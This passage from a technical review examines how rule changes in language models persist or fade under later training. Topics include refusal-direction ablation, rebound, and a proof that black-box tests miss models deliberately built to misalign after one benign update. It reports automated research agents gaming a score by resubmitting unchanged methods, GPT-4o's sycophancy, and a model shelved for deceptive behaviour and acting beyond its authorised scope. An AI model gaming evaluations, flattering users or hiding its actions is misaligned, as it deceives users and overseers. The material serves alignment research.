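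| Model | Policy | OSR, system prompt | OSR, adapter | OSR if the adapter followed its labels exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Health, looser | 69.4% | 33.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Health, stricter | 10.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hate speech, looser | 50.9% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hate speech, stricter | 48.0% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Health, looser | 80.0% | 59.0% | – |
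| Mistral-7B | Health, stricter | 67.4% | 49.5% | – |
| Mistral-7B | Hate speech, looser | 73.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Hate speech, stricter | 58.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

The adapter had a lower success rate than the system prompt in six of the eight conditions. Barreto and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning can increase resistance. The last column, calculated from the class sizes and success rates in the paper, suggests a different explanation for the hate-speech results.

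The overly broad definition of a conflict distorts these scores. For Mistral and the stricter policy, 72 of the 86 "conflicts" are harmless posts that should be allowed under the adapter's own training labels. An adapter that learned its labels perfectly would change its decision on the other 14 and score 16.3%. With only the system prompt, the model removed 37 of the 72 harmless posts, and each of these mistakes counts as a success in the score. The fall from 58.1% to 11.6% could therefore be mostly an improvement. In the other three hate-speech conditions, the adapter scores within a point of what it would if it followed its labels exactly, but errors can cancel out in these totals. Llama's adapter still allowed 6 of the 28 posts that the stricter policy required it to remove.

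Limited training data also weakens the health results. Barreto and colleagues wanted 1,500 examples per condition but had only 527 for the looser policy and 515 for Mistral's stricter one. Most of the labels for the looser policy were REMOVE, and they think this biased the models against the change they were testing.

The results by type of content are better evidence of inertia. The looser hate-speech policy allows posts that are offensive but don't dehumanize anyone. With that policy in the system prompt, Llama still removed 33% of the offensive posts in its conflict set, and Mistral removed 18%. Under the stricter health policy, Llama changed its decision on only 17.2% of false claims. Some of this may be due to gaps in knowledge rather than inertia, because a model that treats a false claim as true will leave the post up under either policy.

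Barreto and colleagues also tried to trace the failures to the training data with TRAK, which compares gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced an answer. Cases where the model kept its old decision generally had lower influence scores. They measured this difference with the AUC, the chance that a random changed case scores higher than a random unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They claim an AUC of at least 0.85 in seven of eight conditions, but their table shows only six, with 0.749 and 0.462 in the other two. In the hate-speech conditions, a high AUC may partly reflect the difference between posts whose labels called for a change and those whose labels didn't.

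### Elasticity and the pull toward earlier behavior

One possible reason for inertia is that a model tends to keep what it learned from most of its data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to retain its original distribution of answers. Rebound is its tendency to return to that distribution under reverse fine-tuning, which happens faster the more deeply developers have aligned it.

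Bach and colleagues summarize the theory in a formula for the pull of a dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ on a model $p_\theta$:

$$F_{\text{elastic}} \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}_i})$$

The pull grows with the size of the dataset and with the change in the model's divergence from it. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment, so its pull should be much stronger. This fits Bach and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on examples with large gradients moves a model back toward its pretrained behavior. Llama-3.1-8B had a KL divergence of 0.51 from its pretrained version after fine-tuning on such examples, compared with 0.68 after fine-tuning on examples with moderate gradients.

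Elasticity pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior, so it doesn't directly predict the return of an old rule that was added in post-training. If the pretrained model would readily answer a question about drug doses, elasticity should help a developer repeal a ban on such answers and make the repeal last. A new ban would be harder to establish and would erode faster. On this theory, tightened rules need more checking after later updates than loosened ones. None of the experiments described here by Ji, Bach or their colleagues tests this prediction on an amended rule.

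### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how fast a behavior changes during fine-tuning. Their simplest case has answers one token long and assumes that training on one answer doesn't directly affect the scores of others. Let $q$ be the probability that the model complies with a rule. Let $\pi^+$ be the distribution of its answers when it complies, $\pi^-$ the distribution when it doesn't, and $p$ the distribution of answers in the new training data. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $q$ by approximately

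$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,q(1-q)\Big[\underbrace{(\pi^+ - \pi^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,q\sum_i (\pi_i^+)^2 + (1-q)\sum_j (\pi_j^-)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force is positive if the new data resembles the model's compliant answers more than its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model. Its sums of squares measure how concentrated the model's answers are. A sum is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.2 if it is equally likely to give any of five answers.

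Suppose a model follows the rule 90% of the time, and one stock refusal makes up nearly nine-tenths of its compliant answers, for a concentration of about 0.8. Its other answers have a concentration of 0.2. The rebound force is then $-0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = -0.70$. If the compliant answers are varied, with a concentration of 0.2, the force is only $-0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = -0.16$. The stock refusal therefore makes the pull away from compliance more than four times as strong. At 10% compliance with varied answers, the force is +0.16, which pushes a model that mostly breaks the rule back toward compliance.

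The word "force" is a little misleading, because a model doesn't change unless someone trains it. If the new data contains exactly the mix of answers the model already gives, the driving force cancels the rebound force and $q$ stays the same. The rebound force matters when the new data lacks those answers, as in most fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, using four datasets whose answers ranged from one fixed template to many styles. They then trained the models to do the opposite, or on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models that had learned from narrower data lost their safe behavior faster, even when they started from the same safety rate. Models trained to misbehave also returned to normal after a few steps on benign data.

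This is a reason to vary the wording of the new answers when amending a rule. Supportive replies to people with emotional difficulties already vary, but a newly tightened rule might be taught with hundreds of copies of one refusal. By this account, such a rule would be easy to lose in the next update.

### Measuring residue by relearning

Huang and colleagues also looked for residue that behavior tests miss. They trained models toward a behavior, trained it away, and then trained them toward the same behavior again. They started this last stage from the checkpoint whose score was closest to the original baseline, so the models looked about equally free of the behavior but had spent different amounts of time learning it at first.

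The longer a model had originally trained on a behavior, the faster it relearned that behavior. This held for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and writing positive or negative film reviews. Huang and colleagues call this effect rehearsal priming. They think the first stage changes which answers the model would give if it complied, and that this change survives after compliance has become rare. New data of the same kind then matches $\pi^+$ more closely, which increases the driving force.

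The evidence comes only from supervised fine-tuning of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using limited data. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of that size, so they say only that the results are consistent with the theory. The last stage also used the same kind of data as the first, so some of the speed could come from familiarity with those texts rather than from a trace of the rule.

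A developer can still measure residue after an amendment by how quickly the model relearns the old behavior. The developer would train isolated copies of the updated model and a control model on a small set of examples of that behavior. The control follows the new rule but never learned the old one; it could be a model retrained from an earlier checkpoint. If the control needs 200 steps to reach a given rate of the old behavior and the updated model needs 50, the residue has reduced the training needed by 75%. The developer should write new examples for this test so that memory of particular texts isn't mistaken for memory of the rule.

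### When behavior returns but the weight edit stays

A developer who changes a rule by editing a model's weights can't always check the edit later by looking at the same weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) show why. They suppressed the refusal direction in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then continued training every weight on ordinary data and measured refusals on 100 harmful prompts. They also made a second edit, which shortened answers.

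The refusal edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the rate was back up to 61%. Glass and colleagues define preservation as

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate at each stage. $\mathcal{P}$ is 1 if the edit keeps its whole effect and 0 if refusals return to their original rate. The average over the five models was 0.31, so the edit lost 69% of its effect. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, it had lost only 2%. The settings differed too much to show that reinforcement learning itself is gentler.

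In the weights, however, fine-tuning restored only about 1% of what the refusal edit had removed along the edited direction. The average over all the experiments was about 0.4%, and no run restored more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along that direction as along a random one, but the change was nearly at right angles to the original pattern (cosine 0.071). Across 20 runs, Glass and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much of the behavior returned and how much of the edit was undone.

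They interpret this to mean that the models learned another way to refuse. This is plausible, but they didn't trace the new mechanism or test whether it used parts of the network that had supported refusal before. The edit may also still have had some effect in SOLAR-10.7B after fine-tuning. The model's refusal rate fell from 60% to 4% after the edit and returned to 62% after fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning raised the unedited model's rate to 79%.

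Glass and colleagues estimate that refusals made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning dataset. Dataset composition could also explain why the brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average, since few examples worked against it. A developer who loosens a rule should therefore search all later training data for answers that follow the old one, including datasets collected for other purposes. The developer should also rerun the conflict cases rather than rely on examining the edited weights.

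### When later training washes out the new rule

A new rule can also fade when the later training data contains nothing about it. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a philosophical specification. One version was only fine-tuned, and the other went through specification midtraining before fine-tuning. The training was meant to reduce harmful behavior in agent scenarios that tempt the model to act in its own interest.

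De la Fuente and Conmy then continued training both models on generic instructions with answers written by Qwen itself. They call the resulting loss of the trained behavior wash-out. At the worst point, the model trained with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. Both recovered accuracy on difficult science questions, so a developer who measured only general ability would have seen an improvement.

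Each result comes from a single training run, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat the difference as a strong indication of direction rather than a precise estimate. They also found that continuing to train the existing adapter eroded the behavior more than training a new adapter on the merged model or updating all the weights, at least with the low learning rates they used.

Training on Qwen's own answers after the original fine-tuning, rather than mixing them in from the start, erased nearly all of the new behavior. The rate of harmful behavior was 41%, about the same as before any of this training, compared with 4% in the separate run with mixed answers. Qwen generated those answers before it learned the specification, so they may have carried its earlier tendencies even though the prompts were unrelated to the new behavior. If so, a developer who uses replay after an amendment should generate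 the stored answers with the updated model or include examples of the new rule in every later mix.

### Undoing an amendment

Sometimes the developer wants the old rule back, perhaps because a court has struck down the law that prompted the change. The most exact method is to restore the checkpoint from before the change. This brings back every earlier behavior, including faults the developer has since fixed, and discards all later training.

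If the amendment is a separate adapter, removing it also restores the original weights exactly, turning $W + BA$ back into $W$, as long as nothing else has changed. But if the developer has since trained a second adapter $B'A'$ on top of the first, removing the first leaves $W + B'A'$, a combination that nobody has trained or tested, and the amendment becomes harder to remove cleanly as more updates depend on it.

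A third option is to train the old rule back in. Rehearsal priming suggests that this could take less training than the rule did originally. The residue that makes an old rule hard to remove can therefore also help restore it. It also makes it easier for someone else who can fine-tune the model to reverse a tightened rule.

Restoring the old behavior doesn't necessarily restore the old model. In the toy model with two rules, the refusal scores are $w+a$ for drug doses and $w+b$ for explosives, and both start at 3 with $w=2$ and $a=b=1$. If the developer repeals the drug rule while training on explosives questions to keep the explosives score at 3, gradient descent on both goals leads to $w=0$, $a=-3$ and $b=3$. The drug score is now −3 and the explosives score is still 3, as intended.

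The developer reinstates the drug rule by training on drug questions alone. This raises $w$ and $a$ by 3 each, which raises the drug score by 6, back to 3. But the explosives score also rises, to 6, so the model refuses 99.8% of those questions instead of 95%. A similar rise in a real model could make it refuse more innocent chemistry questions. If the developer includes explosives questions in the return training and again holds their score at 3, the parameters go back to exactly 2, 1 and 1. Real networks won't return this exactly, but reinstating a rule requires the same protection for the retained rules as amending it did.

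A round trip with ROME has a similar weakness. Let $u = C^{-1}k_*/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, so that the original edit adds $(v_* - Wk_*)u^\top$ to the weights. If the developer saved that matrix and has made no other changes, subtracting it restores the weights exactly. If the developer instead makes a second edit that asks for the old answer, with the same key and the same $C$, the result is

$$W + (v' - Wk_*)\,u^\top$$

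where $v'$ is the value that the algorithm finds for the old answer. This equals $W$ only if $v'$ is the vector that the network used originally. The algorithm stops when the model gives the right answer, and many vectors can produce it. Any other phrase with key $k$ then keeps a share $s(k)$ of the difference. In the exam example, "Cheating on taxes" has a share of 0.9, so it would keep 90% of whatever the round trip left behind.

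Subtracting a saved edit also shifts the values that later edits set for similar phrases, because ROME calculates each edit for the weights as they are at the time. The developer can measure the total residue by comparing the reverted model with the original on all five test sets, not only on the prompts that the edit addressed.

### What black-box tests can't rule out

Each test so far applies to one version of the model. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that black-box tests, which use only a model's answers, cannot guarantee how the model will behave after its next update.

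They start with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of prompts paired with forbidden answers. A model is aligned in their sense if it gives none of those answers. Its alignment is robust to a dataset $\mathcal{V}$ if it still gives none after one gradient step,

$$\theta^+ = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{V})$$

for any step size $\alpha$. They show that, under mild technical conditions, the first property never implies the second, whichever forbidden answers and update data one chooses. Even unlimited questions to the model can't settle whether it is robust.

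The proof relies on different weights being able to compute the same function. For example, two layers might multiply an input $x$ by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the weights $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ give the same output, because $W_2A^{-1}AW_1x = W_2W_1x$. But the gradients depend on the individual matrices, so the same training step can change the two versions differently.

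Single numbers are enough to show this. One model has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and the other has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so both multiply every input by 1. Suppose each is trained for one step on the input 1 with the target 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The first model's weights both become 1.01, and its output rises to 1.02. The second model's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its output rises to 2.00. No test of their outputs before the step could have distinguished them. In a large network, Bakman and colleagues can choose $A$ so that one step produces a specific forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden this way can grow in proportion to the network's spare parameters.

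These results show that for an aligned model there is *some* network that gives identical answers but that a single gradient step would misalign. They do not show that ordinary training produces such networks. Bakman and colleagues had to train language models deliberately to show that they can behave this way. Those models passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty and then failed after one benign update. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a blog post by one of the researchers, reports that the update used 32 ordinary instruction examples. It also says that such extreme fragility is unlikely to arise in benign training, though its author considers the question worth studying.

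Who should worry depends on the assumptions. A company that downloads a model from a stranger can't rule out deliberate sabotage by asking the model questions. A developer that trained its own model has less reason to fear sabotage, but it still faces the ordinary fragility that the wash-out and relearning experiments measured. The definition of robustness is also very demanding, because it covers every step size, including steps far larger than any sensible developer would take.

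The developer can test a particular update before changing the deployed model by training a copy on the planned data, then running the conflict cases and the tests for retained rules on that copy. To learn about updates it hasn't planned, it can try a sample of typical ones, such as fine-tuning on mathematics, programming and customer conversations. If none of 30 randomly chosen updates brings back the old behavior, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of such updates would. This result applies only to the kinds of update in the sample.

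With access to the weights, the developer can estimate an update's effect before making it. For a small step, a refusal score $S$ changes by approximately $-\alpha\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}$. In the example with single numbers, the same calculation for the output predicts a rise of 0.02 for the first model and 1.00 for the second, a difference that black-box testing misses. The estimate becomes unreliable over thousands of steps, so the developer still has to test the trained copy. The blog post also suggests relying more on safeguards outside the model. A separate filter for questions about explosives, for example, would keep working however the next update changed the model's own refusals.

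## Choosing between a patch and retraining

By this stage the developer has an amended rule, a set of tests and some training data, and has to decide how to change the deployed model. The options range from adding a paragraph to the system prompt to training a new model from scratch. The cheaper options take effect sooner and are easier to undo, but they leave more of the old rule in place.

### Seven options

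The times in this table are rough estimates for a developer that already has its tests. They include preparing data but not a full release review.

| Option | Time to effect | Main cost | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Staff time; a longer prompt on every request | Restore the old text | The trained tendency overrides the instruction |
| Classifier that reads the policy | Hours, if it is already running | A second model running on every request | Restore the old policy | It mislabels answers, and it can't make the model help |
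| Learned prefix | A day or two | About 1,000 examples | Remove the prefix | It interferes with other prefixes |
| Adapter | Days | Hundreds to thousands of examples | Remove the adapter, if it is still separate | The change spreads too little or too far |
| Short fine-tune of all weights | Days | The same, plus a full copy of the model | Restore the earlier checkpoint | The model forgets retained rules |
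| Rerun of post-training | Weeks | The whole data mix and every test | Return to the old model | Unrelated behavior changes too |
| New pretraining | Months | Hundreds of thousands of times the compute of a short fine-tune | Return to the old model | The cost is out of proportion to the change |

Repeating pretraining makes sense only if the rule change concerns what the model has read, for example if a court orders the developer to remove certain texts. For any other change, the developer would still have to teach the new behavior in post-training.

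A system prompt is the natural first thing to try, but it often fails to override trained behavior. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an automated agent that starts from one example of bad behavior, generates related prompts and trains the fault away. They tested both prompting and fine-tuning on sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B. With 20 examples of good behavior in its context, the model still failed on 35% of unfamiliar kinds of prompt, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning with an adapter.

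The adapter was riskier on Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on a difficult general-knowledge test fell from 46% to 12% with the settings that had worked for Qwen. The agent could prevent this drop only by using 85% of the training budget for ordinary post-training data, and sycophantic failures then fell by only about 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should put safety data into the general post-training mix rather than keep training a finished model. This supports retraining for any amendment that can wait.

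### A learned prefix

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, November 2025, revised April 2026) proposes a patch that a developer can send to customers like a software update.

A language model first turns each token into a vector. A learned prefix is a block of extra vectors placed in front of those for the user's text. Training can set the extra vectors to any values, so they can steer the model in ways that no written instruction does. Arif and colleagues use 50 vectors. In Llama-2-7B each vector has 4,096 components, so the prefix contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the number of weights in the model. Training the prefix leaves those weights unchanged.

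Training requires a second model that already behaves as the developer wants. In the first stage, the algorithm adjusts the prefix until the patched model imitates the second model's answers. The next stage is DPO, which treats the second model's answer as the better one in each pair and the unpatched model's answer as the worse one. Arif and colleagues discard pairs in which the better answer is still unsafe or is hardly safer than the other. Both stages were necessary. Imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, while DPO alone reduced it but made the text much less fluent. Starting the prefix from the vectors of a written instruction to be safe, rather than from random values, raised the share of prompts with no toxic answer from 34% to 82% on Llama-2-7B.

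For an amendment, the second model could be a different model, or the deployed model with the new rule in its prompt, provided it follows the rule. In one test, a prefix for Llama-2-7B worked at least as well when the example answers came from models of other families.

The next table compares the prefix with a written safety instruction. The toxicity rows show the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer out of 25, and the other rows show the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

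| Test | Unpatched | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Second, safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The prefix clearly does more than the written instruction, but the exact figures are unreliable. The toxic rate of the patched Llama-2-7B is 12.5% in one part of the paper, 18.3% in another and 43.0% in a third. The 18.3% comes from a test with only five answers per prompt, which should have produced the lowest rate of the three.

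Interpreting the perfect scores on harmful requests also requires knowing whether the patched models still answer harmless questions, which the paper doesn't report. For each of the three models tested, the patched model and the safer model have the same fluency score to four decimal places. That could be a copying error, or both models could be giving the same stock refusal every time. A published example from the gender bias test raises a similar concern. One prompt describes a friend who likes the color gray and another describes a friend who likes collecting, but the patched model continues both with the same sentences about a sociable friend who enjoys travel.

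General ability changed little in the two Llama models, but accuracy on exam questions fell from 49.4% to 44.0% in a third model, Aya-23-8B. All three of the researchers' patches made a model more restrictive, and no one has tested whether a prefix can undo a trained refusal, as the mental-health amendment requires.

Arif and colleagues emphasize how little training the prefix needs. It took 1,079 examples and 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with 96 hours for the safer model. But an adapter trained on the same examples took only 2.3 hours and reduced toxicity slightly more, so most of the time saved comes from the small dataset. The prefix also depends on the safer model, so someone must already have spent the 96 hours training it.

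The prefix's main advantages come after training. Its file is 4.7 megabytes, while a full copy of the model is 13 gigabytes, which matters to customers who run the model on their own devices. The prefix added 2.5% to the computation for each answer, and the adapter added 24%. A developer can avoid the adapter's extra computation by merging it into the weights, but the adapter is then no longer easy to remove. The prefix is much less useful to a company that runs one large model on its own servers.

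### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer can also leave the model alone and check its inputs and outputs with a second model. Traditional filters learn a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take the written policy as part of their input, reason about how it applies to a text, and output a label. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that teams can update the policy quickly because the classifier reads it at the time of use. OpenAI has since published policies for teenage users in this form, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, for other developers to adapt.

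OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives their accuracy:

| Model | Every label right, several policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
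| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flagged texts that break the policy and the share of violations that the classifier flags. The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because a text counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every policy. If the test used five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each.

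That is still too many errors for a filter used on its own, and these tests don't measure how well the classifier follows a policy that has just changed. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and needs a lot of computation. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts its Safety Reasoner should examine, and sometimes lets an answer through while the check is running. It recommends classifiers that read a policy when the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are few, and speed matters less.

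Whether the amendment tightens or loosens a rule matters more than any of these figures. A filter can block answers that a tightened rule newly prohibits, but if a rule is loosened, the model will still refuse even after the developer relaxes the filter. For the mental-health amendment, a classifier could at most catch diagnoses in the new supportive answers, or send the relevant prompts to a model that already gives such answers.

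### What the compute costs

A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model computes its output and about four when the algorithm computes the gradient.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs, each with two answers of 500 tokens. That is 20 million tokens, and

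$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^7) = 9.6 \times 10^{17}$$

A modern accelerator chip can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40% utilization, it finishes the training in 40 minutes. DPO also runs the reference model on every answer, which adds a third, for a total of 53 minutes. A model with a trillion active parameters would take 125 times as long, or about 110 hours on one chip, but developers spread such work over many chips.

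Pretraining the same 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 750,000 times as many as the short fine-tune. This would take 500,000 hours on one accelerator, or three weeks on a thousand.

Rerunning post-training falls much nearer the low end of the compute range. Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training pipeline, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. At 1,000 tokens per pair, training the 8-billion-parameter model on those datasets would take about 10 and 47 hours, respectively, on one accelerator. These estimates exclude training on example answers and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate the answers it learns from, which can multiply the compute needed many times over for models that reason at length. Still, compute is rarely the obstacle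 to a small update.

### Labor and testing

Collecting human comparisons takes much longer than training on them. If a rater needs two minutes to compare two answers under the amended rule, 20,000 pairs take 667 hours, or about 17 weeks for one person. That supplies enough data for 40 minutes of training. Relabelling old pairs with a judge model, as TRACE does, avoids most of this work but doesn't perform as well as full retraining.

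Testing can require more computation than training. With 2,300 shared prompts for each of 200 retained rules, the old and new models together generate 920,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, that takes about $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly eight times as many as the fine-tune, not counting the judging. If the verdict changes on 3% of the prompts, people have 13,800 pairs of answers to reread.

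These tests cost about the same for a patch as for a retrained model, because either change could have damaged any rule. A developer that tests a patch properly therefore saves less than the cost of retraining suggests. A patch is cheap mainly when the developer has a good reason to test less, for example when the patch is a filter that leaves the model unchanged.

AI agents may reduce the labor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model on one accelerator for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared their scores. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.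 Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher cost $150, but the total costs were closer. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost up to $960 plus accelerator time, and one person working the maximum of eight hours cost $1,200. For that money, the agents tested about 150 methods and the person proposed one. On the seven faults that people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck.

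Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one fault can make another worse. So when they had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they made it work on all ten faults together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them or increased unnecessary refusals. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

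Anthropic calls this 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but the normal procedure has to instill every behavior Anthropic wants, while the agent worked on only ten faults. The agent's score also comes from the same kind of automated audit it had used to choose among its attempts. In addition, the early version had already had some training on alignment data. It is unknown whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

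The check on general ability in the small-model experiments was lenient too. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of three tests lay entirely below the original model's, so moderate losses could go unnoticed. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

For an amended rule, the agents would have no target until someone had written the conflict cases and the tests for retained rules. Automation would make it easier to find a training method, but the developer would still have to decide what the new rule requires in hard cases, whether it patches or retrains the model.

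### What developers have done

The best-documented emergency change is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The written rules already discouraged sycophancy, so the change was unintended, but OpenAI's response used several of the options above.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two system prompts. The earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the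 course of a conversation.

For a permanent repair, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was refining its core training techniques as well as its prompts. It traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

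Before the release, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by staff and a small experiment with real users. The measured results were good, and the company went ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy. A developer amending a model's rules could likewise run many tests and miss a change in a rule they don't cover. It helped greatly that OpenAI still had the old model, but a developer that has changed a rule because of a new law may not be free to go back.

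When OpenAI revises its Model Spec, it usually takes the slower route of changing the text first and the models later. This is reasonable when the old behavior is tolerable for a few more months.

In a third case, a developer reportedly plans to keep its base model after a failure serious enough to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which relays a report in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI will investigate the cause, use reinforcement learning that rewards the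 right behavior, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. If that plan holds, the company will repeat some of the post-training but none of the pretraining.

### A procedure

These cases and costs suggest the following order of work:

1. Estimate what happens if the old behavior continues until the next retraining. If it would cause serious harm or break a law, patch at once. If it is merely less helpful than it could be, the amendment can usually wait.
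2. Choose the least invasive patch that can make the change. For a tightened rule, start with a filter and a system prompt. For a loosened one, start with the system prompt and move to an adapter if the model keeps refusing.
3. Run the conflict cases, the near neighbors and the retained safety rules on the patched model before release. In an emergency, release a patch that only adds restrictions after a short test and finish the rest while it is running.
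4. Put the amendment into the data for the next post-training run, and search the old data for examples that still teach the previous rule.
5. Test the retrained model without the patch. If it passes, remove the patch and keep a copy.

The first step is to estimate how many errors a patch would prevent and how many it would cause. Suppose an amendment affects 10,000 conversations a day and a patch corrects 70% of them, preventing 7,000 wrong answers. If the patch also spoils 0.1% of the 5 million other conversations that day, it causes 5,000 new wrong answers. Whether to release it then depends on which errors do more harm. A classifier that applies the patch only to relevant prompts could prevent most of the new errors, and building one is often a better use of effort than strengthening the patch.

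The last step matters because a patch that worked on the old model can cause problems on the new one. The developer chose the patch's strength to overcome a tendency that the new model may no longer have. For example, a prompt written to make the old model offer emotional support more often could make the retrained model offer it to people who asked for something else. A learned prefix is even less likely to carry over, because training fitted its vectors to the old model's weights.

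### Letting patches accumulate

A developer could also keep the patches and retrain rarely. Separate patches let it respond within days, withdraw one change without losing the others, and give customers in different countries different rules. If retraining takes months and disturbs behavior that users rely on, a few patches may be safer. This is most plausible when the patches are filters and prompts, which people can read and compare, and when they cover unrelated subjects.

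For patches that training produces, the evidence is discouraging. Arif and colleagues began with a prefix that lowered Llama-2-7B's toxic rate from 100% to 43%, then added a patch against gender bias and another for refusing harmful requests. They tried three ways of combining them:

| Method | Toxic rate after two patches | Toxic rate after three patches |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same prefix further, with old examples mixed in | 58% | 85% |
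| Freeze the old prefix and add a new one beside it | 83% | 93% |
| Train each prefix separately and average them | 100% | 99% |

Each later patch undid part of the first, even in the second row, where the old prefix was still present and unchanged. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation combines the patches. Patches stored in separate files can still interfere with each other because the model processes them all together. A model can also take only a limited number of direct weight edits.

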